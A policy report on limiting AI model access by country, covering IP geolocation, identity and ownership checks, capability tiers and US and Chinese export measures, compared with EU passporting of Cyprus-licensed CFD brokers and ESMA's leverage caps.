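# Limiting AI models by country: lessons from cross-border financial regulation

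## What it means to limit an AI model by country, and why finance is the comparison

Jurisdiction-based access control limits who may use an AI model, or which of its capabilities they may use, based on the user's location, nationality or corporate ownership. Both AI companies and governments impose these limits. Banks, brokers and fund managers have worked under similar limits for decades, with licences, exceptions and website blocks that differ by country.

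The basic question is whether an AI provider can give users in different countries different capabilities, just as brokers routinely offer a product in one country but not in another. Interactive Brokers' *Products, Exchanges and Contracts Search*, a large broker's online catalogue, carries a notice that some products are unavailable in some countries or to some clients. Rules can vary widely, as they do for the contract for difference (CFD), a leveraged bet on a price movement. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO, 2016) surveyed national regulators about such products. Retail clients in the United States could buy CFDs only on a registered exchange, while Spain's regulator reported a year of CFD sales with a nominal value of €288 billion. Binary options, which pay a fixed sum or nothing, counted as gambling in the United Kingdom and were unavailable to retail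 investors in Turkey and Québec.

AI companies already do something similar. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), from the policy institute GovAI, covers 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Of these, 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, and the same was true of 7% in the UK. Providers can also set narrower limits with a capability tier, which is a version of a model, or a set of permitted uses, open only to some classes of user. In the first months of 2026, several specialised models, including GPT 5.5 Cyber and Claude Mythos, went only to selected organisations.

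An AI model can be limited by country. It is much less clear whether such a limit holds against people who want to get around it, and finance has a longer record on that question.

### What a limit attaches to, and who imposes it

Most limits depend on the user's location. Online, the usual tool is geoblocking, which means refusing or changing a service according to where the user appears to be. But location can mean either where someone lives or where they are at the moment. US securities rules on offshore offers use residence, so someone who lives in Ohio remains a "US person" while on holiday in Spain. A website that checks only the visitor's connection would treat the same person as a customer in Spain.

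A limit can instead depend on nationality. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals from two of them, both inside the United States and abroad. Anthropic disclosed the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). An internet connection roughly indicates a user's location but not their citizenship, so a provider that has to sort users by nationality needs their documents.

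The third possibility is an ownership test, which treats a company as belonging to the country of its owners, wherever it is registered. Anthropic introduced one in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), when it stopped serving any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions such as China.

A rule that admits users in France would admit a Chinese engineer who lives in Paris and works for the French subsidiary of a Chinese group. A rule against Chinese nationals would exclude the engineer, as would a rule against Chinese-owned companies. If the engineer moved to a French-owned employer, only the nationality rule would still exclude them.

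It also matters who imposes the limit, because that determines who can lift it. Anthropic set its ownership test itself, in its terms of service. The June order came from the provider's government. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), it was the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models; earlier controls had dealt mostly with chips and computing power. China may impose similar limits. In July 2026, *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (The News International, 2026) reported that the Chinese Ministry of Commerce had spent a month in meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and the startup Z.ai about limiting foreign access to their best systems.

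Finally, the user's own government can block a model. *AI is blocked two ways*, by Voidly, a project that tracks internet censorship, distinguishes government blocks from company blocks by how they work. When a company declines to serve a country, users there can still reach its servers, but the servers reject their requests. When a state blocks a service, networks inside the country drop the connection, regardless of what the company wants.

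In some mixed cases, a company itself decides to hold a product back, but does so because of regulation in the user's country. GovAI's researchers tentatively attribute most of the European delays to regulation, above all data protection law.

### Why finance met the problem first

Financial services cross borders without any goods moving. The World Trade Organization classifies trade in services by where the supplier and the consumer are at the time of the transaction. In one category, the service is supplied from one country into another and neither side travels. For example, a client in Lyon can open an account with a broker in Sydney without anything passing through customs, where an official might inspect it.

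But licences are national. A firm's home regulator is the authority that licenses it, and a host regulator is the authority in another country where it has customers. A firm licensed at home must also meet the host's requirements unless the host grants some relief (Foster, *The Magnificent Seven*, 2024). A firm with customers in thirty countries could face thirty rulebooks, many with much the same requirements.

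If a foreign broker misleads its clients, the people who lose money live in the host country, so the home regulator has less reason to spend its staff on them. Several regulators in IOSCO's 2016 survey described an extreme case, in which a firm's home country forbids it to sell to local customers but neither licenses nor supervises its sales to foreigners. Regulators from the United States, Brazil, France and Singapore, among others, had encountered foreign sellers without the necessary licence. Some of these sellers gave false addresses or registered their websites anonymously, which made them hard to trace.

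Host regulators face a trade-off, which IOSCO (2015) set out in the final report of its Task Force on Cross-Border Regulation. Opening the market gives local customers more choice and brings in capital, but it can also weaken investor protection and import risk from abroad.

People can use an AI model that runs on its developer's servers from another country, much as they can use a brokerage account. The comparison is weaker for licensing, because most countries don't license AI models. A host country that objects to a foreign model therefore has fewer options than a financial regulator has between allowing it and blocking it.

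### How a host can treat a foreign firm

The strictest ordinary option is a full local licence. The foreign firm applies like any domestic one, follows the same rules and answers directly to the host regulator. IOSCO calls this national treatment. In Hong Kong, for example, a firm that actively markets a regulated service to the Hong Kong public needs a Hong Kong licence, even if it does so from abroad. Under this approach, the quality of supervision in the firm's home country hardly matters, so the host regulator doesn't have to judge it.

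A passport lets a firm licensed in one EU country serve customers in all the others after a notification. This is demanding for the countries involved because each relies on the others' supervisors to apply a common set of rules. In 2015, IOSCO knew of only one treaty-based passport system, the EU's, and doubted that the central oversight behind it would be easy to recreate elsewhere.

Equivalence lies between the two: the host decides that a foreign country's rules are good enough to stand in for its own. Regulators mostly compare what the two systems achieve rather than their texts line by line, but this still takes considerable work. For one arrangement with the United States, the Australian regulator assigned a senior employee full time for two and a half months and then sent an executive to Washington for another month. Equivalence can reach many firms and countries. At the time of IOSCO's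 report, 638 foreign firms were using Australia's equivalence relief, and Foster counts thirty-nine countries with at least one equivalence decision from the EU.

A host country can also grant an exemption, which lets foreign firms supply some services without a local licence. The UK's exemption for "overseas persons" does this for certain activities without assessing the firm's home rules. Exemptions are usually narrow. Foster describes cross-border access as generally limited to a specified service, from a specified class of supplier, to a specified class of client. The permitted clients are often professionals. Australia's equivalence relief covers only wholesale clients, and several of the US exemptions for foreign brokers are for dealings with institutions. Capability tiers are fairly similar, because both restrict access partly by the customer's sophistication instead of by country.

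Under an exception called reverse solicitation, an unlicensed foreign firm may serve a client who approached it entirely on the client's own initiative. US rules exempt foreign brokers that carry out "unsolicited" trades, and the UK has a related test of whether the business came from a "legitimate approach". The exception is meant to let a country stop foreign firms from canvassing its residents without banning those residents from buying services abroad.

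Finally, the host can prohibit unlicensed sales and expect foreign firms to keep its residents out. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) applied this approach to websites in its *Statement of the Commission Regarding Use of Internet Web Sites* (1998). A foreign firm could post an offer that Americans could read, and it did not have to register with the SEC as long as it did not target the United States. In practice, the firm had to post a prominent and specific disclaimer and adopt procedures "reasonably designed" to prevent sales to US persons, such as asking for an address or telephone number before the sale. The SEC also mentioned, in a footnote, technology that recognises a visitor's country. Insights (2025), a journal for securities lawyers, still presented the test as current guidance.

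### Protection and denial

The SEC expected some Americans to give false addresses or buy through nominees abroad, and it decided that a seller with adequate procedures would not be at fault when they did. But if a buyer paid from a US bank or gave a US social security number, the seller was on notice and had to check before going ahead. A screening page that hinted at ways past it was not evidence of good faith. American issuers had to put their offshore offers behind something like a password, because their securities were likely to flow back into the US market.

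This tolerance makes sense because the rule existed to protect US investors, and an investor who lies to get past it mostly puts their own money at risk. If the block turns away nineteen people in twenty, it achieves most of its purpose.

A different purpose is denial, which means keeping a capability away from particular people because of what they might do with it to others. Anthropic gave reasons of this kind for its ownership test. It argued that companies under Chinese control could be compelled to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and could use its models for military purposes or for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A block that stops nineteen in twenty such users may achieve very little if the twentieth is a well-funded laboratory. These users also have the most reason to try to get around a block, and Anthropic acknowledged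 that companies from restricted regions had kept getting access, for example through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere.

The two purposes also give governments different incentives. A host government wants to limit a harmful financial product, while the home regulator may be indifferent. When an AI capability is dangerous, the home government may well insist on the limit, even though the host would like its companies to have the model. Lessons from investor protection therefore only partly apply to denial. Financial sanctions, which forbid dealings with named countries and people, are the closer parallel.

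### Hosted models and open weights

All of this assumes that the provider can still refuse access, as it can with a hosted model. The model stays on the provider's servers, and users reach it through a website or an API, the interface through which software sends requests. The provider can check each account, refuse a request or withdraw the model. It cannot recall answers it has already sent, so distillation, which uses a model's answers to train another model, is a worry even for hosted models.

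Open weights are model parameters published for download. Once they are published, the developer no longer controls access. A licence can forbid use in a given country, but nothing in the file enforces it, so a government that wants to limit foreign use of an open model has to act before publication. Most Chinese laboratories release their models with open weights, and Fortune (2026) noted in June that these models remained available when that month's order took Anthropic's two models offline. A separate Fortune report (2026) said the Chinese talks in July covered both open and closed models, including some not yet public.

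### The seven cases

Three of the cases below are from finance: the use of the EU investment passport by brokers in Cyprus, reverse solicitation, and the penalties on crypto exchanges and payment firms with weak location blocks. The other four concern AI: the country lists of AI companies and the resale of access in China, the US order of June 2026, European rules and the products that companies withheld from Europe, and US efforts to control remote access to AI chips. Together they include limits by location, nationality and ownership, imposed by each of the three parties, for protection and for denial. All seven have a public record, which biases the selection. Most evidence of evasion comes from enforcement actions and company disclosures, which omit people who got round a limit without being caught.

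## How a provider tells where a user is and varies what the user gets

An AI provider has to infer a user's location, nationality and employer from the connection, the payment details and any documents the user submits, and each of these can mislead. Suppose the Chinese engineer in Paris from the earlier example, who works for a Chinese group's French subsidiary, sends a question to a hosted model from the office. The provider can run seven kinds of check, and they don't all point to the same country.

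| Check | What it indicates | What it would show for the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| IP address | Where the connection appears to come from | France |
| VPN and proxy detection | Whether the IP address is a reliable guide | Possibly a company VPN |
| Payment card | The country of the issuing bank | France |
| Phone number | The country that the number belongs to | France |
| Identity document | Who the person is, and sometimes their nationality | A Chinese national, if the document is a travel passport |
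| Company records | The country of registration, and sometimes the owners | A French company with a Chinese parent |
| Usage patterns | Whether the account resembles others that broke the rules | Probably nothing |

A provider that only wants to follow a list of countries could check just the IP address. To enforce a nationality rule or an ownership test, it needs documents and company records, which cost more and take longer.

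### IP addresses and VPNs

Every request includes an IP address, a number the provider's servers use to send the reply to the right place. Commercial databases match ranges of these addresses to countries. Providers usually start with this lookup because it costs almost nothing and the user doesn't have to do anything.

Bowers's *Authorize access to language model providers based on country* contains the code for one such check in Zed, a code editor that passes users' requests to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. When a request arrives, Zed's server reads a two-letter country code from Cloudflare, the network company that relays the traffic, and checks whether it is on the model provider's list of supported countries. If it isn't, the server refuses the request with error 451, "Unavailable For Legal Reasons". The server also refuses requests with no country code and requests from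 Tor, a network that hides users' addresses.

Zed's check uses only the country of the user's connection and ignores the account details it receives, so a customer who travels to an unsupported country would lose access there. The list of supported countries for Anthropic includes Ukraine, with a comment excluding Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk, but the code compares whole countries and can't apply the exception. Because Zed's server contacts Anthropic for the user, Anthropic sees Zed's address instead of the user's and has to rely on Zed for the check.

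The lookup is accurate for most people. In *Geolocation accuracy*, the supplier MaxMind estimates that its own products identify the right country 99.8% of the time. At that rate, a service with ten million users would place 20,000 of them in the wrong country. Within the United States, the estimate falls to about 80% for the state and 66% for the city, so a rule that treats parts of a country differently is much harder to enforce this way.

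Independent tests roughly agree. *Lost in the Prefix* (Nabi, Bliton and colleagues, 2026) compared four databases with 37,302 observations of known location in 175 countries, and each database placed fewer than 1% of them in the wrong country. The typical error was 179 to 207 kilometres on mobile networks and 3 to 16 kilometres on fixed lines, but most of the mobile errors stayed within the right country. The wrong-country errors were clustered. Two of the databases each placed 167 observations from Fiji, all on satellite connections, in the United States. A provider using either database would have let those users in if it barred Fiji and turned them away if it barred the United States.

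The databases differ much more on addresses registered in one part of the world but used in another. *WHEREIS* (2026) reports that the supplier IPinfo detected 65% to 92% of such address blocks, depending on the regional registry, while its competitor DB-IP detected 7% to 38%.

The high country-level accuracy figures mostly describe users who aren't hiding their location. Nabi and colleagues removed addresses that probably belonged to VPNs, services that route traffic through another place so that the user appears to be there. MaxMind's *IP geolocation accuracy* puts country accuracy above 99% "especially when excluding VPN usage". MaxMind acknowledges that it may be able to locate a VPN's server but can't locate the person behind it.

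Providers can therefore add a check for VPNs and other proxies, typically by comparing the user's IP address with lists of known VPN servers and data centres. A match shows that the IP address is a poor guide to the user's country, but not which country the user is in. The lists miss new services and any that resemble an ordinary home connection, and the country-level accuracy figures don't measure how often this happens. Refusing every VPN would also block many honest users, including employees whose company routes all its traffic through one office.

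When a location check goes wrong, an honest user may not know why. In a single unconfirmed account on Google's developer forum, *Gemini API Suddenly Blocked with “User location is not supported”*, a user in Vietnam described being blocked after three months of normal use, with an error message that gave little explanation. Connecting through the United States made no difference, so Google was probably not relying on the current IP address alone.

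### Cards, phone numbers and identity documents

The first digits of a payment card identify the bank that issued it, and so the bank's country. A phone number starts with a country code. Both can be better evidence than an IP address of where someone is settled, because opening a bank account or a phone contract often requires local paperwork. Neither establishes nationality, and there are few public error rates for either. Honest people keep foreign cards and numbers for years after they move, while prepaid cards and rented numbers may reveal little about the person using them. A free account may not require a card.

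If a user's payment card and internet connection indicate different countries, a provider could treat the mismatch as a reason to check further, as the SEC did with payment from a US bank.

For stronger evidence, a provider can run a know-your-customer (KYC) check, verifying who a customer is, and often who owns it, before and during service. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a check in which the user presents a physical government ID and may have to take a live selfie. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the images. Anthropic rejects photocopies, scans and digital IDs. It says that blurry photos and expired documents can cause failures, and that most people who fail succeed on another attempt, but it gives no failure rate.

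An ID check is a much greater burden on honest users than an IP lookup, and some of them won't have an acceptable document or won't want to hand it over. According to Windows Report's *Anthropic May Require Some Claude Users to Verify Identity With Government IDs*, Anthropic mainly checks accounts it has flagged for possible fraud, and the check gives the user an alternative to an immediate ban.

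An identity check also doesn't necessarily establish nationality. Anthropic accepts driving licences, and the engineer in Paris could well hold a French one. Under a nationality rule, a provider would have to require every user to show a passport or similar document. When the US government imposed such a rule in June 2026, Anthropic took both models offline instead of sorting its users. Even a perfect document check verifies only the person who opened the account, and someone else may be using it a month later.

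### Company owners and usage patterns

To verify an organisation, Anthropic asks for its legal name, address and registration number. These identify the company and the country where it is registered, but not its owners. To apply its 50% ownership test, Anthropic has to trace the company's direct and indirect owners. In some countries the public register lists only the immediate shareholder, which may be another company in a third country with a less open register.

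Even with complete records, whether a customer is barred can depend on how the provider counts indirect stakes. If a Chinese group owns 80% of a holding company that owns 60% of the customer, the group controls both companies, but its share of the customer is 80% of 60%, or 48%. The ownership check has no general accuracy figure because no one has a complete list of true owners to test it against. It also creates paperwork for honest companies, especially those with many investors, and a sale of shares can make the result out of date.

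Finally, a provider can look at how accounts behave. Activity that fits another time zone, many accounts on one card, or a long series of systematic questions might suggest a barred user or an attempt at distillation. These signals don't establish a location, a nationality or an owner, because a night-shift worker in Madrid could look suspicious and a careful barred user could look normal. Providers disclose little about how accurate the signals are.

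Even a fairly good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a service has 10 million users, of whom 1%, or 100,000, are barred. Its detector catches 90% of the barred users and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It flags 90,000 barred users and 198,000 permitted ones, so only 31% of its 288,000 flags are right. It misses the other 10,000 barred users. If only 0.1% of users were barred, about 4% of the same detector's flags would be right.

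If the provider closed every flagged account, it would lose more than two permitted users for each barred user it removed. This is a good reason to follow a flag with an identity check instead of a ban, as Anthropic does for some accounts. But in this example, 198,000 permitted users would then have to produce documents.

### What the provider can change

Once a provider has classified a user by location, the simplest response is to refuse service. Zed's code blocks all of a provider's models at once, from small, cheap ones to the most capable, although nothing technical prevents a provider from treating them differently.

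The provider can also answer with a different model. Anthropic already does this based on the question instead of the country. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that cybersecurity questions flagged by safeguards usually go to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, and flagged biology questions to Opus 5. Companies that use the API must set up this fallback themselves. The trade publication VKTR reported in June 2026 that the safeguards on the first version, Fable 5, triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, and that users would be told which model was answering. A provider could use the same routing for everyone in a particular country.

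A stricter safety filter is another option. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, describes filters on Google's Vertex AI platform that let customers set how strictly to block hate speech, dangerous content, harassment and sexually explicit material. A company could choose a different setting for each country it serves. It could also leave out a single feature, such as web search or voice.

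A provider can tell the model where the user is and let it adapt, but *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models* (Col and Chan, 2026) found that this can affect answers that have nothing to do with location. The study gave five models open-ended prompts with no geographic content and added the user's country. Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, referred to the country in 0.04% of its answers without that information and in as much as 31.7% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 16%. Another model wrote about the tide in Kiribati when a user supposedly located there asked for a metaphor about time. Even a user profile with the location "Unknown" raised Llama's rate of geographic references.

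Col and Chan's results suggest that a provider should, where possible, keep the user's location out of the prompt and apply regional limits in the software around the model. They didn't test whether a model would follow legal rules for a given country, though.

### Where data is processed and who may ask

Cloud companies also sell regional settings that control where a request is processed, and these are easy to confuse with access limits. AWS's *Regional availability by models* lists three for Bedrock, Amazon's platform for hosted models. A request can stay in one AWS region, move among regions in a wider area such as the EU, or go to any supported commercial region in the world. Customers choose among these mainly to comply with laws or contracts about where their data may go. Anthropic similarly charges 10% more to process Fable 5.2 requests only in the United States.

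**A setting for where data is processed does not control who may use the model.** A customer in Jakarta can choose US-only processing and still receive the answer in Jakarta. The setting does not check the customer's location, nationality or owners.

Customers can also have access to a model without being able to keep the processing in their own region. According to AWS's list, customers who connect through Frankfurt, Stockholm or Milan can use Claude Fable 5.1 only with global routing, so they can't keep the processing in the EU, which they can do with Claude Opus 5.5. This difference would matter to a data protection authority, but not to a government that wants to keep a capability away from certain people, because customers who connect through those cities can use both models.

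### One model in two capability tiers

Since June 2026, Anthropic has offered its most capable models in two tiers, beginning with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The current pair, from November, is Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, they are the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 is on general sale, with the safeguards for cybersecurity and biology described above. Mythos 5.2 goes only to customers that Anthropic has vetted.

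Security teams apply through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has three levels of its own:

- **Defense Access** covers work such as incident response and malware analysis. Individuals can apply, and Anthropic aims to decide in two days.
- **Red Team Access** is for organisations that carry out authorised attacks on computer systems, with up to 75 users each. They have to show evidence such as an industry accreditation, staff certifications or a redacted test report. The target is two weeks, but high demand has made reviews slower.
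- **Specialized Access** is for testing critical systems such as power grids, with up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government.

Individuals verify their identity with a photo ID, and organisations also give their registration details. All applicants describe their security work, and organisations must meet security requirements that become stricter at higher levels. The listed criteria don't include nationality, but a provider could add a nationality or ownership test to the same application.

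Anthropic also tries to control what happens after approval. By default, customers may use the programme only for their own organisation's security. Work for clients needs separate approval, and Anthropic doesn't yet approve products that let clients prompt the model themselves. These terms prohibit the kind of resale that gives users in China access to ordinary Claude accounts. Anthropic warns that even approved users may find legitimate work blocked.

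Outsiders cannot easily tell how much capability a provider withholds from the lower tier. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic reports scores of 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2. On its cybersecurity tests, where the gap should be much larger, it reports a version 5.2 score only for Mythos.

Having two tiers makes expensive checks more practical. Most users are content with the general version and never have to show a document, so Anthropic can concentrate its reviews on the relatively few who want the restricted capabilities.

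### What geofencing is meant to stop

Ansari's survey rates twenty mechanisms, including geofencing, which it calls "jurisdiction-bounded inference". Geofencing gets the highest readiness rating, "currently deployable", as do fourteen other mechanisms. The rating means only that at least one major provider uses the underlying technology commercially.

Ansari then rates how well each mechanism stops adversaries, grouped by role and capability. Geofencing is rated adequate against users with few resources, partial against those with moderate resources, and inadequate against the most capable, such as intelligence services and sophisticated criminal networks. The ratings are the same for deployers, the companies that run a model for others. A state-level deployer can run a model on its own machines, where the platform's controls don't reach. Geofencing doesn't apply to developers or to people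 who retrain a model, because they do their work before anyone sends the model a request.

Verifying the identity of account holders gets the same ratings as geofencing. Licensing and access control, where the provider authorises each customer and sets what that customer may use, is rated somewhat higher, as adequate against moderately capable users and partial against the most capable. This is consistent with the argument for vetting customers individually when a capability is dangerous.

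Ansari assigned these ratings alone, by judgement. A second person checked the readiness ratings of seven of the twenty mechanisms and agreed exactly on five. The geofencing category also combines controls on where processing happens with limits on who may use a service. Most of the product features Ansari lists under it, including AWS's and Anthropic's regional settings, control where processing happens. OpenAI's list of supported countries is the main one that limits who may use the service. The "currently deployable" rating is therefore stronger evidence that providers can keep data in a region than that they can keep people out. Combining the two may also explain why Ansari rates geofencing irrelevant to industry self-regulation, even though AI companies impose country lists on themselves.

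### When a small leak matters

Geofencing that stops most ordinary users but few determined ones could still be worth having, depending on whether the limit is meant to protect people or to deny access.

Suppose 50 barred groups try to reach a model, and each independently has a 5% chance of getting in. The chance that all of them fail is 0.95^50, or about 8%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 92%. On average, two or three groups get in.

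This is a good result if the aim is protection. Of 50 retail investors, 47 or 48 would stay out of a risky product, and the harm grows roughly in proportion to the number who get through.

When the aim is to deny access, the first group to succeed may cause most of the harm. To bring the chance that any group succeeds below 10%, the provider would have to cut each group's chance from 5% to about 0.2%. None of the error rates above suggests that location checks alone could achieve this against people trying to evade them.

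The 92% figure also depends on barred groups succeeding or failing independently. They may instead share methods or buy access from the same reseller. The chance that at least one gets in could then be lower, but one weakness could let in many groups at once.

Denial can still be partly effective, however, when a barred user gets in. Distillation takes a large number of answers, so a laboratory that loses its account after two days may gain very little. For that kind of misuse, how much barred users can extract before the provider notices may matter more than how many get in.

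## The EU investment passport and the brokers licensed in Cyprus

An EU country normally can't keep out a broker licensed in another EU country, so it relies on the broker's home regulator to protect its own residents. In the 2010s, many online brokers based themselves in Cyprus and sold high-risk products to retail clients across the EU, and Cyprus's small regulator was responsible for most of their supervision.

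### How a licence in one country opens the others

The passport for brokers is part of the EU's investment services directive, MiFID II. A company in Cyprus that wants to sell to clients in Germany over the internet first applies for a licence from its home regulator, the Cyprus Securities and Exchange Commission (CySEC), which examines its managers, shareholders and organisation. Under Article 6 of the directive, the licence is valid throughout the EU for the services it covers.

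The broker then notifies CySEC that it intends to operate in Germany, listing the services it will offer and any agents it will use. CySEC has one month to forward the notice to the German regulator, BaFin, and the broker can then start. Article 34 of the directive sets out these steps. The broker doesn't need BaFin's approval, and Germany can't add its own requirements on matters the directive covers.

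Brokers can send a notice with little effort or expense, so notices are a poor guide to where they have clients. Of the 239 investment firms that CySEC supervised in 2020, 230 had sent one but only 164 served clients in other countries, according to ESMA's *Peer review on supervision of cross-border activities of investment firms* (2022).

Under Article 35, also in the ESMA rulebook, CySEC can hold back the notice for a German branch if it doubts the broker's administration or finances. If the branch opens, BaFin supervises how it treats its clients, and can examine it and demand changes. But an online broker doesn't need a branch, and without one CySEC supervises its conduct towards German clients too.

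BaFin can still step in under Article 86 of the directive, but it needs "clear and demonstrable grounds" for believing that the broker is breaking the rules, and it must first refer its findings to CySEC. If CySEC's response is inadequate and the broker continues to act in a way that clearly harms German investors, BaFin can, after informing CySEC, take its own measures, such as stopping the broker from starting new transactions in Germany. BaFin can also refer the dispute to ESMA.

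Host countries have a more direct power over products. Under a companion regulation, MiFIR, a national regulator can restrict a product sold "in or from" its country. In advice to the European Commission, ESMA (2020) explained that brokers from a country with looser product rules must follow the stricter rules of another country when they sell to retail clients there. So Germany can ban a product for German clients even though it can't require the broker to have a German licence. It has to consult the other countries affected and usually give a month's notice. ESMA then publishes an opinion on whether the measure is justified, but the regulator can go against that opinion if it explains why.

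### Products that lost most clients money

A contract for difference (CFD) pays the client the change in the price of an asset, such as a currency or a share, that the client never owns. The client puts up only a fraction of the position's value, called the margin. At leverage of 100 to 1, a margin of €1,000 supports a position worth €100,000, and a 1% move against the client wipes out the €1,000. A bigger move could leave the client owing the broker money.

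A binary option is simpler. Suppose a client stakes €100 on the euro rising over the next five minutes and gets back €180 if it does and nothing if it doesn't. The client has to win about 56% of these bets to break even.

National regulators found that 74% to 89% of retail accounts typically lost money on CFDs, with average losses of €1,600 to €29,000 per client. They also found consistent losses on binary options. ESMA published these findings in March 2018, and LeapRate's *ESMA confirms 30x max CFD leverage and Binary Options ban* reproduces the announcement. The ranges come from separate national studies, so they don't give a single rate for the EU or for brokers in Cyprus.

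Cyprus was a major base for this business. By 2020, 148 of its 239 investment firms offered services in CFDs. Germany, Italy and Spain were the main foreign markets for Cypriot investment firms.

In 2018, ESMA used a new power to restrict products without waiting for each national regulator to act. It banned the sale of binary options to retail clients from 2 July and restricted CFDs from 1 August (ESMA, 2018). The most important restriction was a cap on leverage, which was lower for assets with more volatile prices. Brokers also had to close a client's positions when the money in the account fell to half the required margin.

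| Underlying asset | Maximum leverage | Largest position with €1,000 | Adverse price move that forces a close-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major currency pairs | 30:1 | €30,000 | 1.7% |
| Other currency pairs, gold, major share indices | 20:1 | €20,000 | 2.5% |
| Other commodities and share indices | 10:1 | €10,000 | 5% |
| Individual shares and other assets | 5:1 | €5,000 | 10% |
| Cryptocurrencies | 2:1 | €2,000 | 25% |

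The last two columns are calculated for a client who has one position, deposits only the minimum margin and pays no fees. ESMA calibrated the caps to a 5% probability of a forced close-out to treat the different assets consistently. Brokers also couldn't let retail clients lose more than they had put in, and had to publish the percentage of their retail accounts that lost money.

ESMA could impose these measures for only three months at a time. It renewed them three times and let them expire in July 2019. By then, most national regulators had adopted or were preparing permanent rules.

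The binary options ban worked well among licensed firms. ESMA reported that the EU generally no longer had an authorised retail market for them, and that national regulators had found few breaches. For CFDs, the number of retail accounts, the trading volume and the total money in the accounts all fell from a year earlier. Clients paid much lower costs, and fewer accounts went into negative equity, but the share of profitable accounts stayed about the same. The caps seem to have reduced clients' losses without improving their chance of making a profit.

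### Clients who moved outside the limits

Some of the fall in retail trading was probably trading that moved to where the caps didn't apply. The caps protected only retail clients, so clients could avoid them without leaving the EU by getting professional status, and the number who asked for it went up. In July 2019, ESMA warned brokers about rewarding clients for making this change.

The other route was to move a client's account to a non-EU company in the same group. The client could then stay with a familiar brand without the EU leverage cap. In the same statement, ESMA said that some EU brokers were marketing this option, and it told brokers not to give retail clients incentives to take it. It also reminded non-EU firms that, without an EU authorisation or registration, they could serve EU clients only through reverse solicitation.

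Later that year, ESMA asked the market for evidence about the measures and received ten responses, eight of them from firms or industry associations. Several said that retail clients were trading more with unregulated or non-EU providers. Respondents also said that some brokers had set up new departments offshore or referred clients to a non-EU provider, and that others had repackaged similar bets in a different legal form.

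Some brokers wanted looser rules, so they had a commercial reason to emphasise these leaks. But ESMA replied that it and the national regulators already knew about the practices, so there is little doubt that they happened. ESMA didn't report how many clients had moved or how much money they had taken with them, so it's hard to say how much of the apparent fall in trading was real.

The passport's ordinary safeguards didn't cover these moves. CySEC could supervise a broker's Cypriot company and punish it for pushing clients abroad, but another regulator oversaw the foreign company that received the account. A stricter EU rule also made the foreign account more attractive to anyone who wanted high leverage.

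### One broker, different limits for each country

When ESMA's temporary measures ended, CySEC proposed permanent limits on CFDs that would vary with the client's country of residence. If a Cypriot broker sold to someone in another EU country with its own CFD rules, CySEC would apply the same rules as that country. Clients everywhere else, including Cyprus and countries outside the EU, would get a standard set based on ESMA's measures.

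CySEC argued that brokers would otherwise have to work out case by case which country's rules applied. In its *Opinion of the European Securities and Markets Authority* (2019), ESMA objected that Cypriot brokers' clients would get weaker protection in countries that had chosen weaker rules. It wanted effective protection for retail clients "regardless of their location", but found the rest of CySEC's proposal justified.

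According to a separate ESMA opinion, Poland planned lower margin requirements, and so higher leverage, for experienced retail clients. Under CySEC's proposal, a Cypriot broker could have offered the same terms to experienced clients in Poland, which a single strict minimum for all its clients would have prevented.

CySEC and ESMA disagreed about which limits brokers should apply, but both assumed that a broker could apply different limits to clients in different countries. CySEC wanted to make compliance easier for brokers. ESMA worried that firms would exploit the differences between national rules, and it advised all the other national regulators to adopt rules at least as strict as its own had been.

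### Thirteen supervisors for 239 firms

ESMA's peer review examined how six national regulators had supervised sales to retail clients in other EU countries between September 2018 and August 2020. Cyprus stood out:

| Home country | Investment firms active in other EU countries | Complaints about cross-border business | Requests from other regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyprus | 164 | 4,194 | 372 |
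| Luxembourg | 52 | 96 | 31 |
| Germany | 203 | 15 | 19 |
| Malta | 26 | 147 (half the period) | 6 |
| Czech Republic | 10 | 1 | 14 |
| Netherlands | Unknown | 52 | 2 |

Cyprus had more firms with large numbers of foreign clients, so some of the difference in complaints is to be expected. But it received about 26 complaints for each investment firm active abroad, compared with about two in Luxembourg. Complaints per client would be a better measure, but ESMA didn't report them.

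CySEC had the equivalent of 13 full-time staff to supervise its 239 firms, not counting those who handled licences and passport notices. Eight did the ongoing supervision and five worked on investigations and enforcement. On average, a supervisor was responsible for 30 firms that CySEC had classed as high or medium-high risk. CySEC had 83 such firms in all, and it planned on-site visits to only 17 of them in 2020.

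CySEC's board found 38 infringements related to cross-border business, and in 20 cases it imposed a sanction or agreed a settlement. The sanctions and settlements came to just over €3 million, an average of about €150,000 each. The board closed 11 cases without enforcement action. More than half of the cases that led to a sanction, a settlement or the surrender of a licence involved firms that faced at least one other measure in the years before or after, often for similar failures.

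In one case, CySEC first concluded that a firm would comply only if it permanently stopped phoning its clients, except to make a welcome call or to help a client who asked. CySEC then settled for an auditor's report and a signed statement from the firm's directors that the problems had been fixed. ESMA considered this kind of intervention "too little and/or too late".

CySEC often answered host regulators' requests for help after the deadline, and some of its late replies contained only further questions. It couldn't tell ESMA its average response time. These delays matter because a host regulator must go through the home regulator before it can use Article 86.

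The other five regulators had weaknesses too. None of the six had a supervisory framework specifically for cross-border business, and BaFin didn't regularly collect data on where its firms were active. None could show that it monitored marketing in languages other than those it normally accepted from firms, usually the national language and English. CySEC could therefore miss a Cypriot firm's sales calls in Italian even if it had plenty of staff.

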